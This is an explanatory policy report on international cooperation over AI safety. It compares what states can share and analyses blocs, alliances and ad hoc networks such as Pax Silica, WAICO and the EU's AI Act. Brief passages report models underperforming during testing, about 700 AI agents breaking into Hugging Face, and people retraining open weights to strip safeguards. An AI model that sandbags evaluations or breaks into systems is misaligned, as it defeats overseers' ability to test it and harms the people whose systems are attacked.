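# How states cooperate on AI safety: blocs, alliances and ad hoc networks, and what each can share

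## What states could share about AI, and who holds it

States cooperate on AI safety to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. They do this through standing blocs, security alliances and loose networks that their agencies form for a single task. Much of this cooperation involves sharing knowledge of what AI models can do, reports of accidents and attacks, or the models themselves. Some of these are far more dangerous to share than others, and governments usually have to get what they want to share from a private company first.

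### Frontier models, weights and hosted access

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of billions or trillions of numbers called the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers, and they can then be stored like any other data. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run and alter the model without its developer's involvement.

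Most people use frontier models through hosted access, without access to the weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests through a programming interface (an API), and the model runs on computers that the developer controls. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 45 reached users through an API, more than by any other route. A developer that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, cut off a customer, repair the safeguards or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer loses all these controls over a downloaded copy, and that the new holder can retrain the copy for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, and the developer may never know. Some developers deliberately publish a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight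 model.

Outsiders with hosted access can copy part of a model's ability without its weights by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a technique known as distillation. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. Even so, a government that arranges hosted access for an ally can end it at short notice. If it hands over the weights instead, it has to rely on the ally's good faith and computer security from then on.

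### Three things to share, and how they differ

Capability information is knowledge of what a model can do or soon will, including test results, test methods and forecasts. One example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which British and American government testers examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They set Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers published on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the company's deadline for releasing the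 weights.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, through accident, misbehaviour or misuse. In July 2026, for example, some 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Another state can learn from an incident report what happened and, if the report arrives soon enough, what to look out for at home. Sharing a model's weights means giving another state a copy of the model.

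Four properties matter for a decision to share, and on these the material compares roughly as follows.

| | Can the sharer undo it? | Does it help build stronger or more harmful AI? | How fast does it lose value? | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability information | No | Plain results a little, detailed test methods more | Within months, as new models appear | Only with access to the model |
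| Incident reports | No | Little, unless they describe an unrepaired weakness | Warnings very fast, lessons slowly | Seldom, since the evidence stays with the company |
| Weights | No, though a host can withdraw hosted access | Yes, directly | The lead goes within months, the ability stays | Yes, by running the model |

Nobody can take back any of the three, so the first column matters mainly in combination with the second. A state that tells a rival too much about a test loses a secret, while one that shares weights gives the rival a working system. Hosting platforms can remove published weights, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will find a copy stored elsewhere. The same review describes how people who hold the weights retrain a model on harmful examples until its safeguards fail.

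Much information about capabilities is harmless by comparison, but the methods used to test for them are riskier to share. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to get its best performance out of it, and anyone can use the same techniques to get better results from a model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction raised models' scores on many tasks, and developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some products. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warned that leaked results could also point a competitor towards lines of research it would otherwise have passed over.

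Incident reports vary even more in sensitivity. Thurnherr recommended that the British and American testing bodies give their foreign counterparts shared definitions of an incident by default, but withhold detailed reports of cyber break-ins at frontier companies, because these reveal weaknesses in the companies' defences. It has also become easier to exploit a published flaw before users are protected. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported, in a study on its *Open-weight models* page, that a freely downloadable model, GLM-5.3, had turned published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

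The time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones is a fair measure of how quickly weights become outdated. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and at six to seven months for cyber abilities alone. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British institute's own estimate for cyber was four to seven months. A state that guards a model's weights is therefore protecting a lead of perhaps half a year, and a test result that shows where the frontier stands becomes outdated about as quickly. A model can still do harm after it loses that lead. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, from which UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it a way in. A downloaded copy will still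 be able to do this in two years unless the companies improve their defences.

Of the things states could share, model weights best allow the recipient to check claims about a model. CAISI (2026) ran the published weights of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, on cloud computers, and first reproduced one of the developer's own scores to check its setup. It then gave the model nine tests, two of which the developer could not have trained for. DeepSeek's figures showed the model to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's figures matched it with one released eight months earlier. A government that had only DeepSeek's results could not have found this difference. Even with the weights, tests may not show everything a model can do, because models have become better at telling a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models underperformed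 during testing.

Incident reports are the hardest to check. The company whose system misbehaved holds the logs that would confirm a report, and the recipient cannot see what the sender left out or which incidents the sender never reported. Public databases do not fill this gap because, as Bucknall and colleagues note, they draw on news articles, so they miss incidents that no journalist heard of.

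### Companies hold most of it

Governments build almost none of these models. Industry produced 91.6% of the notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, led by OpenAI (19), Google (12) and the Chinese company Alibaba (11). By country, the United States had 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Britain, France and Canada had one each. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier". American companies lead at the frontier and Chinese companies are some months behind, so nearly every other state that worries about frontier AI is worried about models built abroad.

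The companies also know more than outsiders about what data went into a model, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests. They run systems in-house that are more capable than anything on sale. They also disclose less than they used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest models, and developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

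Some governments have set up AI safety institutes to test AI models themselves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the early ones, in Britain, the United States and Japan, as technical government bodies without regulatory powers that test advanced models, do research and help write standards. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. These are now called the AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), respectively. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten other countries have since founded similar bodies. The most important tests for sharing are pre-deployment evaluations, which take place before a model's release, while there is still time to act on the results.

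An institute without regulatory powers has to ask companies for access to their models. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that give it models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the models' full abilities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public has never seen. Britain also relies on voluntary agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI cannot compel companies to hand over anything. Even so, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August 2026 that no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The European Union instead imposes binding duties through its AI Act.

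A company that shares information voluntarily can word its commitments as it likes. The safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says that it "may" provide government agencies with unredacted safety information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down for this wording. A company can also stop sharing if it fears its secrets will be passed on. Thurnherr thought companies would likely do this if an institute shared their information too widely, and noted that an institute may not know what to ask for.

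Anything one state shares with another has usually passed through both the company and the home government, and either can withhold it. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Access resumed for at least some models in October. Narayan said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country reliant on "someone else's technology" has to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is.

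### Why states would cooperate, and why they hesitate

The most obvious reason for states to cooperate is that AI can cause harm across borders. Companies in one country sell models in many others, and a cyberattack or an escaped AI agent can cause damage far from where the developer trained the model. The affected country may have no authority over the developer and may know only what others tell it about the model.

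Duplicating tests is also expensive. Testing takes scarce specialists, and the institutes' budgets are small compared with the cost of the models. Araujo and colleagues report budgets of around £100 million until 2030 for the British institute and $10 million in 2024/25 for the American one. A joint test, such as the one of Kimi K3, saves each side part of the work. Thurnherr cautions that some duplication is worthwhile because a second team may find the first one's mistake, and this seems right for such a young science.

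Rivals may also misjudge each other. Depending on the yardstick, China's best models in the spring of 2026 were two months behind the American ones (DeepSeek's tests), eight months behind (CAISI's), or 2.7% behind on a performance score, the March figure in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). These numbers measure different things and need not contradict one another, but a minister who hears only the two-month estimate will feel more hurried than one who hears only the eight-month estimate. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments find it harder to accept safety measures that slow their own developers when they believe other countries are not doing the same. Better information could ease the pressure to hurry, or increase it if the rival turned out to be close.

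Sharing carries both security and commercial risks. Bucknall and colleagues list four worries a state might have about doing safety research with a rival. The work may advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than the state itself, let the rival plant a back door in shared tools, or expose other national secrets, since studying an AI threat to the power grid, for example, requires describing the grid. An institute that shares a company's unreleased results may also be giving them to that company's competitors.

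The race for a lead is probably the hardest obstacle, because even when cooperation benefits both sides, the one that benefits less falls behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a September 2026 essay calling for a safety slowdown that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger for the US and the world". Chinese officials object to safety measures that would keep their companies from catching up. Still, the two governments agreed that month to keep talking, and the United States proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that such a system requires the two sides only to admit that they are vulnerable to the same things, not to trust each other first.

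The United States helped a rival on those terms in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Both countries gained from fewer accidental detonations, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Bucknall and colleagues thought the best candidates for an AI equivalent were methods for one party to verify that another is keeping its promises, and common safety protocols, which mostly record what all sides already know. They rated joint testing of models as harder.

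## Blocs, alliances and ad hoc networks: definitions and borderline cases

In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration in San Francisco on protecting the supply chains behind AI. All ten belong to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative that covers minerals, chips, energy and data centres. The American announcement, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), called the group a "coalition". Maxwell's *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (2026), on the news site SFist, called the group an alliance and the signatories allies. Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* described Pax Silica and its Chinese-led counterpart as blocs. In China, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle".

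These words raise different expectations. An ally might expect to be told secrets and helped in a war, while a coalition member might expect neither. India, which has long avoided military alliances, was one of the ten signatories.

### Three forms and six tests

Writers on AI use the terms "bloc", "alliance" and "ad hoc network" loosely, and scholars of international relations have no single set of definitions that covers all three. This report therefore uses working definitions based on what members do, not on what they call themselves. A bloc is a standing group of states with a common programme on many issues, usually centred on a leading power and set apart from outsiders. An alliance is a group of states with lasting security commitments to one another and settled procedures for exchanging secrets. An ad hoc network, or opportunistic network, is a group of states or their agencies that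 cooperate on one task while it suits them, without binding duties.

Six questions help to tell them apart.

| | Bloc | Alliance | Ad hoc network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join? | States that accept the programme, often by invitation of the leading power | A few trusted states, with the consent of existing members | Anyone useful for the task, including a rival |
| What do members owe one another? | Support for the programme, ranging from a political promise to binding law | Some form of help with security, usually under a treaty | Nothing binding |
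| How many issues does it cover? | Many | Security and whatever bears on it | One |
| How long is it meant to last? | Indefinitely | Indefinitely, through changes of government | As long as the task is useful to the members |
| Who leads or decides? | A leading power or common institutions | Each government, though the strongest has most influence | Each participant, case by case |
| What rule governs information? | Members favour one another over outsiders, but few rules protect secrets | Secrecy grades, vetted staff and originator control | Each participant releases what it chooses |

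Originator control is the rule that whoever receives a secret may not pass it on without the consent of the state it came from. It lets a government share a secret with one ally without worrying that a second ally will get it.

Few real groups match a column in every row. The same problem arises in *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020), which lists 149 informal organisations of states that fit its definition and documents another 235 borderline cases.

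### Who joins, and how many

In 1965 the economist James Buchanan published a theory of clubs that helps explain why some groups of states stay small. A club good is a benefit that members enjoy together and can deny to outsiders, such as a private swimming pool. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) applies the theory to states. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost, while the benefit to each member rises at first and then falls as the club gets crowded. If *n* members split a cost *C* equally and each receives a benefit *B(n)*, each does best at the size where *B(n)* − *C/n* is largest.

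If governments split the £6 million cost of testing a model equally, a third partner cuts the bill for each of the first two from £3 million to £2 million, but a twelfth saves the other eleven only about £45,000 each. Twelve governments can read a test result as easily as three, but the chance of a leak grows with each new member, and the twelfth government's officials can leak as much as the third's. A group that shares secrets should therefore stay small. Warnings about a flaw that companies have already repaired can be shared more widely, because each extra country that receives one can protect its computers without harming the others.

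A small group may also find it easier to agree. In "Minilateralism", a 2009 article in *Foreign Policy*, Naím urged governments to bring together the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. He put this "magic number" at 21 for nuclear proliferation and about 20 for climate change, since the 20 largest polluters produced 75% of greenhouse gas emissions. Minilateralism concerns only the size of a group, so a bloc, an alliance or an ad hoc network could be minilateral if it is small.

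The number of states needed to cooperate on AI safety depends on the task. The United States and China might be enough for an agreement on how companies develop frontier models, but they are rivals. To test an unreleased American model, the United States needs only a partner with good testers.

Naím argued against universal bodies and negotiations, which try to include nearly every country. He pointed out that the last successful global trade deal was reached in 1994, by 123 countries, and the last significant agreement on nuclear proliferation in 1995. He overstated the case somewhat, since nearly every country adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, but that agreement succeeded partly by letting each country choose its own target.

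The United Nations differs from a bloc, an alliance or an ad hoc network mainly in that practically any state may join. It covers almost every issue, has a founding treaty and permanent staff, and gives a voice to countries that have no frontier developer but are affected by other countries' models. It is poorly suited to sharing secrets, since a warning about an unrepaired flaw would reach 193 governments, some of which run hacking operations. Naím expected excluded countries to call small groups undemocratic, and answered that any country willing to follow the rules should be able to join later. This works for a safety standard, which loses nothing when another country adopts it, but not for model weights.

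### What allies owe one another

Alliance treaties do not always require members to defend one another. The Lieber Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, examined five defence arrangements in the Indo-Pacific and found that none obliges partners to defend each other militarily. The partners agree to build up their defences and to "act" if one of them is attacked, without specifying how. Poast and Dancy (2026), in *Alliance treaties*, likewise find that treaties set terms for military cooperation but leave governments considerable flexibility. Some treaties require mutual defence, while others require members only to consult or to stay neutral.

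States have reasons to keep their commitments vague. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described allies as fearing both abandonment, in which a partner fails to help, and entrapment, in which a partner drags them into a conflict over interests they do not share. He credited both concepts to the political scientist Michael Mandelbaum. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. A state that firmly supports its ally is less likely to lose it, but the ally may then take more risks because it expects help. Firm support also gives the state less bargaining power over the ally than a weak and ambiguous commitment would.

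How much each side has to fear depends on how much it needs the other. Snyder observed that NATO's European members depended directly on the United States for their defence, but the United States did not depend on them in the same way. America's allies are in a similar position over access to frontier models. When the White House reportedly moved to delay British testing in September 2026, Britain had no comparable models of its own. Hosted access is an ambiguous commitment in Snyder's sense, and by his reasoning Washington would probably want to keep it ambiguous. Allies also risk entrapment, because they may have to join American restrictions on China to keep their access.

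### Informality, secrecy and how long groups last

States can cooperate for decades without a treaty. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) define an informal intergovernmental organisation as a high-level association of three or more states that rests on openly stated expectations, meets repeatedly and has neither a treaty nor a secretariat. One example is the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to stop shipments linked to weapons of mass destruction. It has no legal status or headquarters, and each country decides case by case whether to join an exercise. It is an ad hoc network by most of the six tests, but its membership grew sevenfold and it was still active in 2020.

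Security was the main purpose of 32% of the informal organisations on Vabulas and Snidal's list, compared with 4% of formal ones. They suggest that governments avoid binding commitments where sovereignty matters most and value meetings that leave few votes or papers behind. By contrast, Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in 2018 that strong formal organisations are uniquely well suited to guarding secrets. The many informal groups on nuclear exports show that governments often prefer informality for sensitive matters, but they do not show that such groups leak less. An intelligence alliance offers another way to keep secrets, with detailed rules and vetted staff but no international secretariat to hold the files.

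The informal groups also lasted surprisingly well. Of the 149 on the list, 130 still existed in some form in 2017, and the 94 that had remained fully informal were 19 years old on average. The other 13% had ended without a replacement, compared with 34% of formal organisations in a separate count. However, informal groups are younger and have had less time to fail. Vabulas and Snidal also acknowledge that they were more likely to find established groups, so an arrangement that collapsed after two meetings may be missing from the list. Still, an ad hoc network can last, even though its members have no duty to stay once the task stops being useful to them.

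Vabulas and Snidal do not count networks of lower-level officials, who deal with technical matters and cannot make broad political commitments for their governments. Much of the practical work on AI safety takes place at this level. The legal scholar Anne-Marie Slaughter drew attention to such networks in 2004, including those of police investigators and financial regulators who exchange information directly with their foreign counterparts. The AI safety institutes belong in this category because their staff can agree on how to run a test but cannot promise that a minister will release the result.

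### Borderline cases

**Kazakhstan** joined the American-led Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later it became one of 29 founding signatories of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese-led body based in Shanghai. In October RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* counted 25 signatories of Pax Silica and found that only Kazakhstan also belonged to WAICO. Kazakhstan needs technology from both the United States and China. Its two national supercomputers run on chips from the American company Nvidia, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence.

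If a bloc is set apart from outsiders, belonging to two rival blocs should be difficult. The US State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of a related American statement on AI that membership of competing initiatives could be incompatible with Pax Silica. Mint's *U.S. Asks Countries To Pick Sides In AI Race With China* quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The department had not publicly adopted this position in late August, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026).

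The two memberships hardly conflict on paper. The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, and Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, access to computing or controlled technology. Both groups count as blocs because each has a leading power and a programme that covers many issues, but neither yet does much to separate members from outsiders. Restrictions may develop by subject instead of by country. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said in January that minerals and chip manufacturing "raise different levels of sensitivity". Kazakhstan mines about 40% of the world's uranium, and the United States could keep buying it while excluding Kazakhstan from sensitive AI projects.

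**The European Union** requires far more of its members than either group does, because they must obey its laws, including the AI Act. Common institutions make those laws, with no single leading power. Vabulas and Snidal place supranational bodies near the most organised end of a spectrum that starts with almost no organisation. The EU's treaty contains a mutual-defence clause, though most members rely on NATO. The EU is still better described as a bloc, because it covers many issues and leaves national security, including intelligence, to each member. It also belongs to another bloc, Pax Silica. Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative* lists it as a signatory of the declaration, alongside member states such as Germany and the Netherlands.

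**Five Eyes**, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, counts as an alliance because it combines lasting ties with settled procedures for exchanging secrets. It has no mutual-defence clause, but those procedures matter more for sharing information about AI. Most of its members have security commitments to one another under other treaties, chiefly NATO and ANZUS, the 1951 pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. New Zealand fits least well, because the United States suspended its ANZUS obligations to New Zealand in 1986 in a dispute over visits by nuclear ships. New Zealand nevertheless remained in Five Eyes.

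**The US-China incident channel**, which the United States proposed in September 2026, is an ad hoc network with two members. It covers one task, has no treaty basis and lets each government decide what to report. Although "network" is an odd word for two countries, none of the six tests depends on the number of members. The 2020 list of informal organisations includes only those with at least three members, but Vabulas and Snidal included pairs in their earlier paper because they saw no theoretical reason to leave them out.

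Talking to a rival can unsettle allies. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary Edward Grey saw that Britain's closer ties with France and Russia alarmed Germany, but he feared losing both partners if he tried to reassure Germany. Snyder thought that the United States and the Soviet Union were freer to conciliate each other because their allies had no alternative partner. If the same is true of AI, the United States can share incident reports with China without losing its allies. But Kazakhstan's double membership suggests that some smaller partners do have an alternative.

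**A company's list of approved foreign users** is a commercial arrangement until a government gains a say over who is on it, though it can look like an ad hoc network. A developer may restrict a powerful model to selected organisations, including foreign companies and government agencies, which may all use it for the same task, such as finding software flaws. The company chooses the users, sets the terms by contract and can remove anyone. Vabulas and Snidal allow private firms to take part in an organisation of states as long as states are the primary members, and here they are not. Once a government has a say over the list, a place on it may depend on the user's country, and the company is helping to carry out its home government's foreign policy.

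### What each form is likely to share

These definitions suggest that blocs should be best at sharing things that many countries can use without harming one another, such as safety standards, definitions of an incident and access to chips. Few blocs have the procedures to protect secrets, and their members may have little in common beyond the programme. Regular exchanges of unpublished test results across a large bloc would count against this hypothesis. A bloc that can make binding law should also obtain incident reports that companies would otherwise withhold.

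If the hypothesis is right, allies should share the most sensitive capability information, including results from unreleased models, as well as incident reports that describe unrepaired weaknesses. They should also offer each other hosted access more readily than members of other groups do. Even allies will probably rarely share weights, because a state that hands over a copy loses the leverage that Snyder described. The hypothesis would be doubtful if allies learned no more, or no sooner, than other friendly countries.

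Ad hoc networks are probably well suited to sharing urgent warnings and methods for a particular test, because a few specialists can start work without waiting for a treaty. Rivals can probably use them too, if the information helps both sides avoid an accident and gives neither much of an advantage. Members should not share anything that would be dangerous for a former member to have.

The form of cooperation may matter less than who controls the models. In that case, Britain could gain or lose access to a frontier model from one month to the next while all its treaties stayed the same.

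## Blocs: the US-led, Chinese-led and European groups

Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) bring together dozens of countries, but neither is known to require its members to share test results, incident reports or model weights. The European Union requires companies to disclose information about AI models, but member governments receive only part of it.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025, when Jacob Helberg signed its founding declaration with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, made up of 24 countries and the EU. Taiwan takes part without having signed.

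The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States picked the members of Pax Silica mostly for what they can supply. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have energy and money to invest. The Biden administration's chip-export rule of January 2025 had instead sorted countries into tiers. The UAE, India and Singapore, all in the second tier, objected to a rule that would hold them at least a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration dropped the rule, and all three countries have since joined Pax Silica.

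The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, lists frontier models among the areas for partnership. Its signatories say they will try to give "trusted partners" access to the technologies behind AI. This would cover an American company selling hosted access to a Japanese ministry, but it gives the ministry no right to buy it. The declaration also calls for "trusted information networks", meaning communications equipment, fibre-optic cables and data centres rather than a channel for warnings. The signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies against "undue access, influence, or control" over sensitive technologies. The declaration does not require members to test models or to tell each other about test results or accidents.

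On 25 June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, in the same month that the US government made Anthropic bar foreigners from its two newest models. Helberg told The National that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to growth-friendly policies over strict regulation. A government with light rules has fewer legal means of obtaining test results and incident reports from companies, so it has less to share with its partners. The EU, which regulates AI more strictly than most of the group, joined Pax Silica that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

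Only ten of the 25 signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. The text, which Tulsa Today printed in full, defines two things the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power supplies, communications networks and the digital platforms that run them. The declaration does not mention model weights, but a frontier model's weights easily fit the first definition. If the signatories apply it that way, they will be cooperating to prevent the theft or illicit transfer of weights. The declaration does not require them to share weights, test results or incident reports with each other.

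The signatories also resolved to set up working groups, and the American announcement proposed five. One would deal with "SI security and resilience" (SI is the US government's term for AI), and seems the most suitable group for comparing test methods or reporting incidents. The other four would cover innovation-friendly policy, the adoption of AI in key sectors, cooperation along the supply chain, and safe harbours and security hubs for that supply chain. The declaration sets no deadline for this work.

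In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean defends the initiative but lists critics' complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada's absence suggests that safety testing had little to do with the choice of members, because Canada belongs to Five Eyes and has its own AI safety institute. The Atlantic Council would like Pax Silica to develop common AI standards, mainly so that American products can meet the rules of the countries that buy them. Standards would also be the easiest way for such a mixed group to contribute to safety.

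### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025. He warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies, according to Moscow 24's *РФ и КНР подписали соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества* (2026). Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan, Kenya and Serbia, according to the list in RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026). Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of the month, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives the total as 38. Neither list of signatories includes a member of the G7 or the EU, and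 China is the only signatory with developers close to the frontier.

Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO is based on a treaty. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the treaty creates an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software.

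Russia's digital ministry described the terms more fully to Kommersant, calling the document a framework agreement under which members coordinate their efforts, exchange skills and good practice, and run joint research and pilot projects. Members are also to develop common approaches to assessing the effectiveness and safety of AI systems, which is the clearest safety provision in the ministry's account. The agreement does not regulate technology transfer or the exchange of source materials, and cooperation is voluntary and subject to each country's laws. Under these terms, as described, members do not have to share test results, incident reports or model weights with each other.

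Members also do not have to use Chinese models, which clearly mattered to the Russian government. A law that the Russian parliament passed in July 2026 reserves the label "sovereign" for models developed at every stage by a Russian company and run on Russian infrastructure. The ministry said Russia wants to use WAICO to promote its language models and to influence international standards and methods for evaluating AI. A common safety test would therefore have to satisfy at least two governments that each want it to suit their own industry.

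Xinhua's report of the signing and the Russian ministry's account describe no council, secretariat or voting rule, so it is hard to tell who would run such a test or settle a dispute about it. China is the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty and receives other countries' approvals. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. China was the first founding member to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia accepted it within two weeks, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree. The date may therefore apply only to Russia's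 acceptance, and the treaty as a whole may not yet be in force.

China has so far promised developing countries mostly training and applications. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in partnership with bodies such as the African Union, and a Chinese system for early weather warnings in 30 countries. A country with little AI industry may well value this help more than a test report it lacks the staff to use. None of these pledges requires China to reveal anything about its companies' most capable models.

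### The European Union

The EU's AI Act directly binds developers that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based. Companies that offer general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, must keep technical documentation ready for national authorities and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The documentation covers the model's size, training and test results, including some details that the largest American companies no longer publish. Openly released models are exempt from this duty unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

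The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, as frontier models do. Developers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, guard the models against theft and report serious incidents.

The AI Office first asks a company for its documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. If the answers are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access through an API or other means, including to the source code. It can also start such tests to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after its panel of scientific advisers raises an alert. If a company refuses or supplies misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission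 can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Unlike British and American testers, the AI Office does not, at least in law, depend on what companies agree to show it.

Member states do not automatically see what the AI Office learns. If a Spanish authority is investigating a recruitment tool built on an American model, and the developer will not explain how the model works, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The Office then has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the tool breaks the law. Authorities can do this only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the EU has postponed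 the duties on such systems by 16 months, which moves the first of them from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, authorities will probably get little information this way. National representatives also sit on the European AI Board, which the AI Office must consult before it tests a model, but this does not entitle them to the company's files.

Everyone who receives information under the Act must protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may ask only for information that is strictly necessary, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission and the member states may also pass confidential material to regulators in non-EU countries with which they have confidentiality arrangements. In principle, this could give Britain a second source of information on American models if Washington withheld access. But the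 Act refers to regulatory authorities, and Britain's AISI has no regulatory powers, so it is doubtful whether it would qualify.

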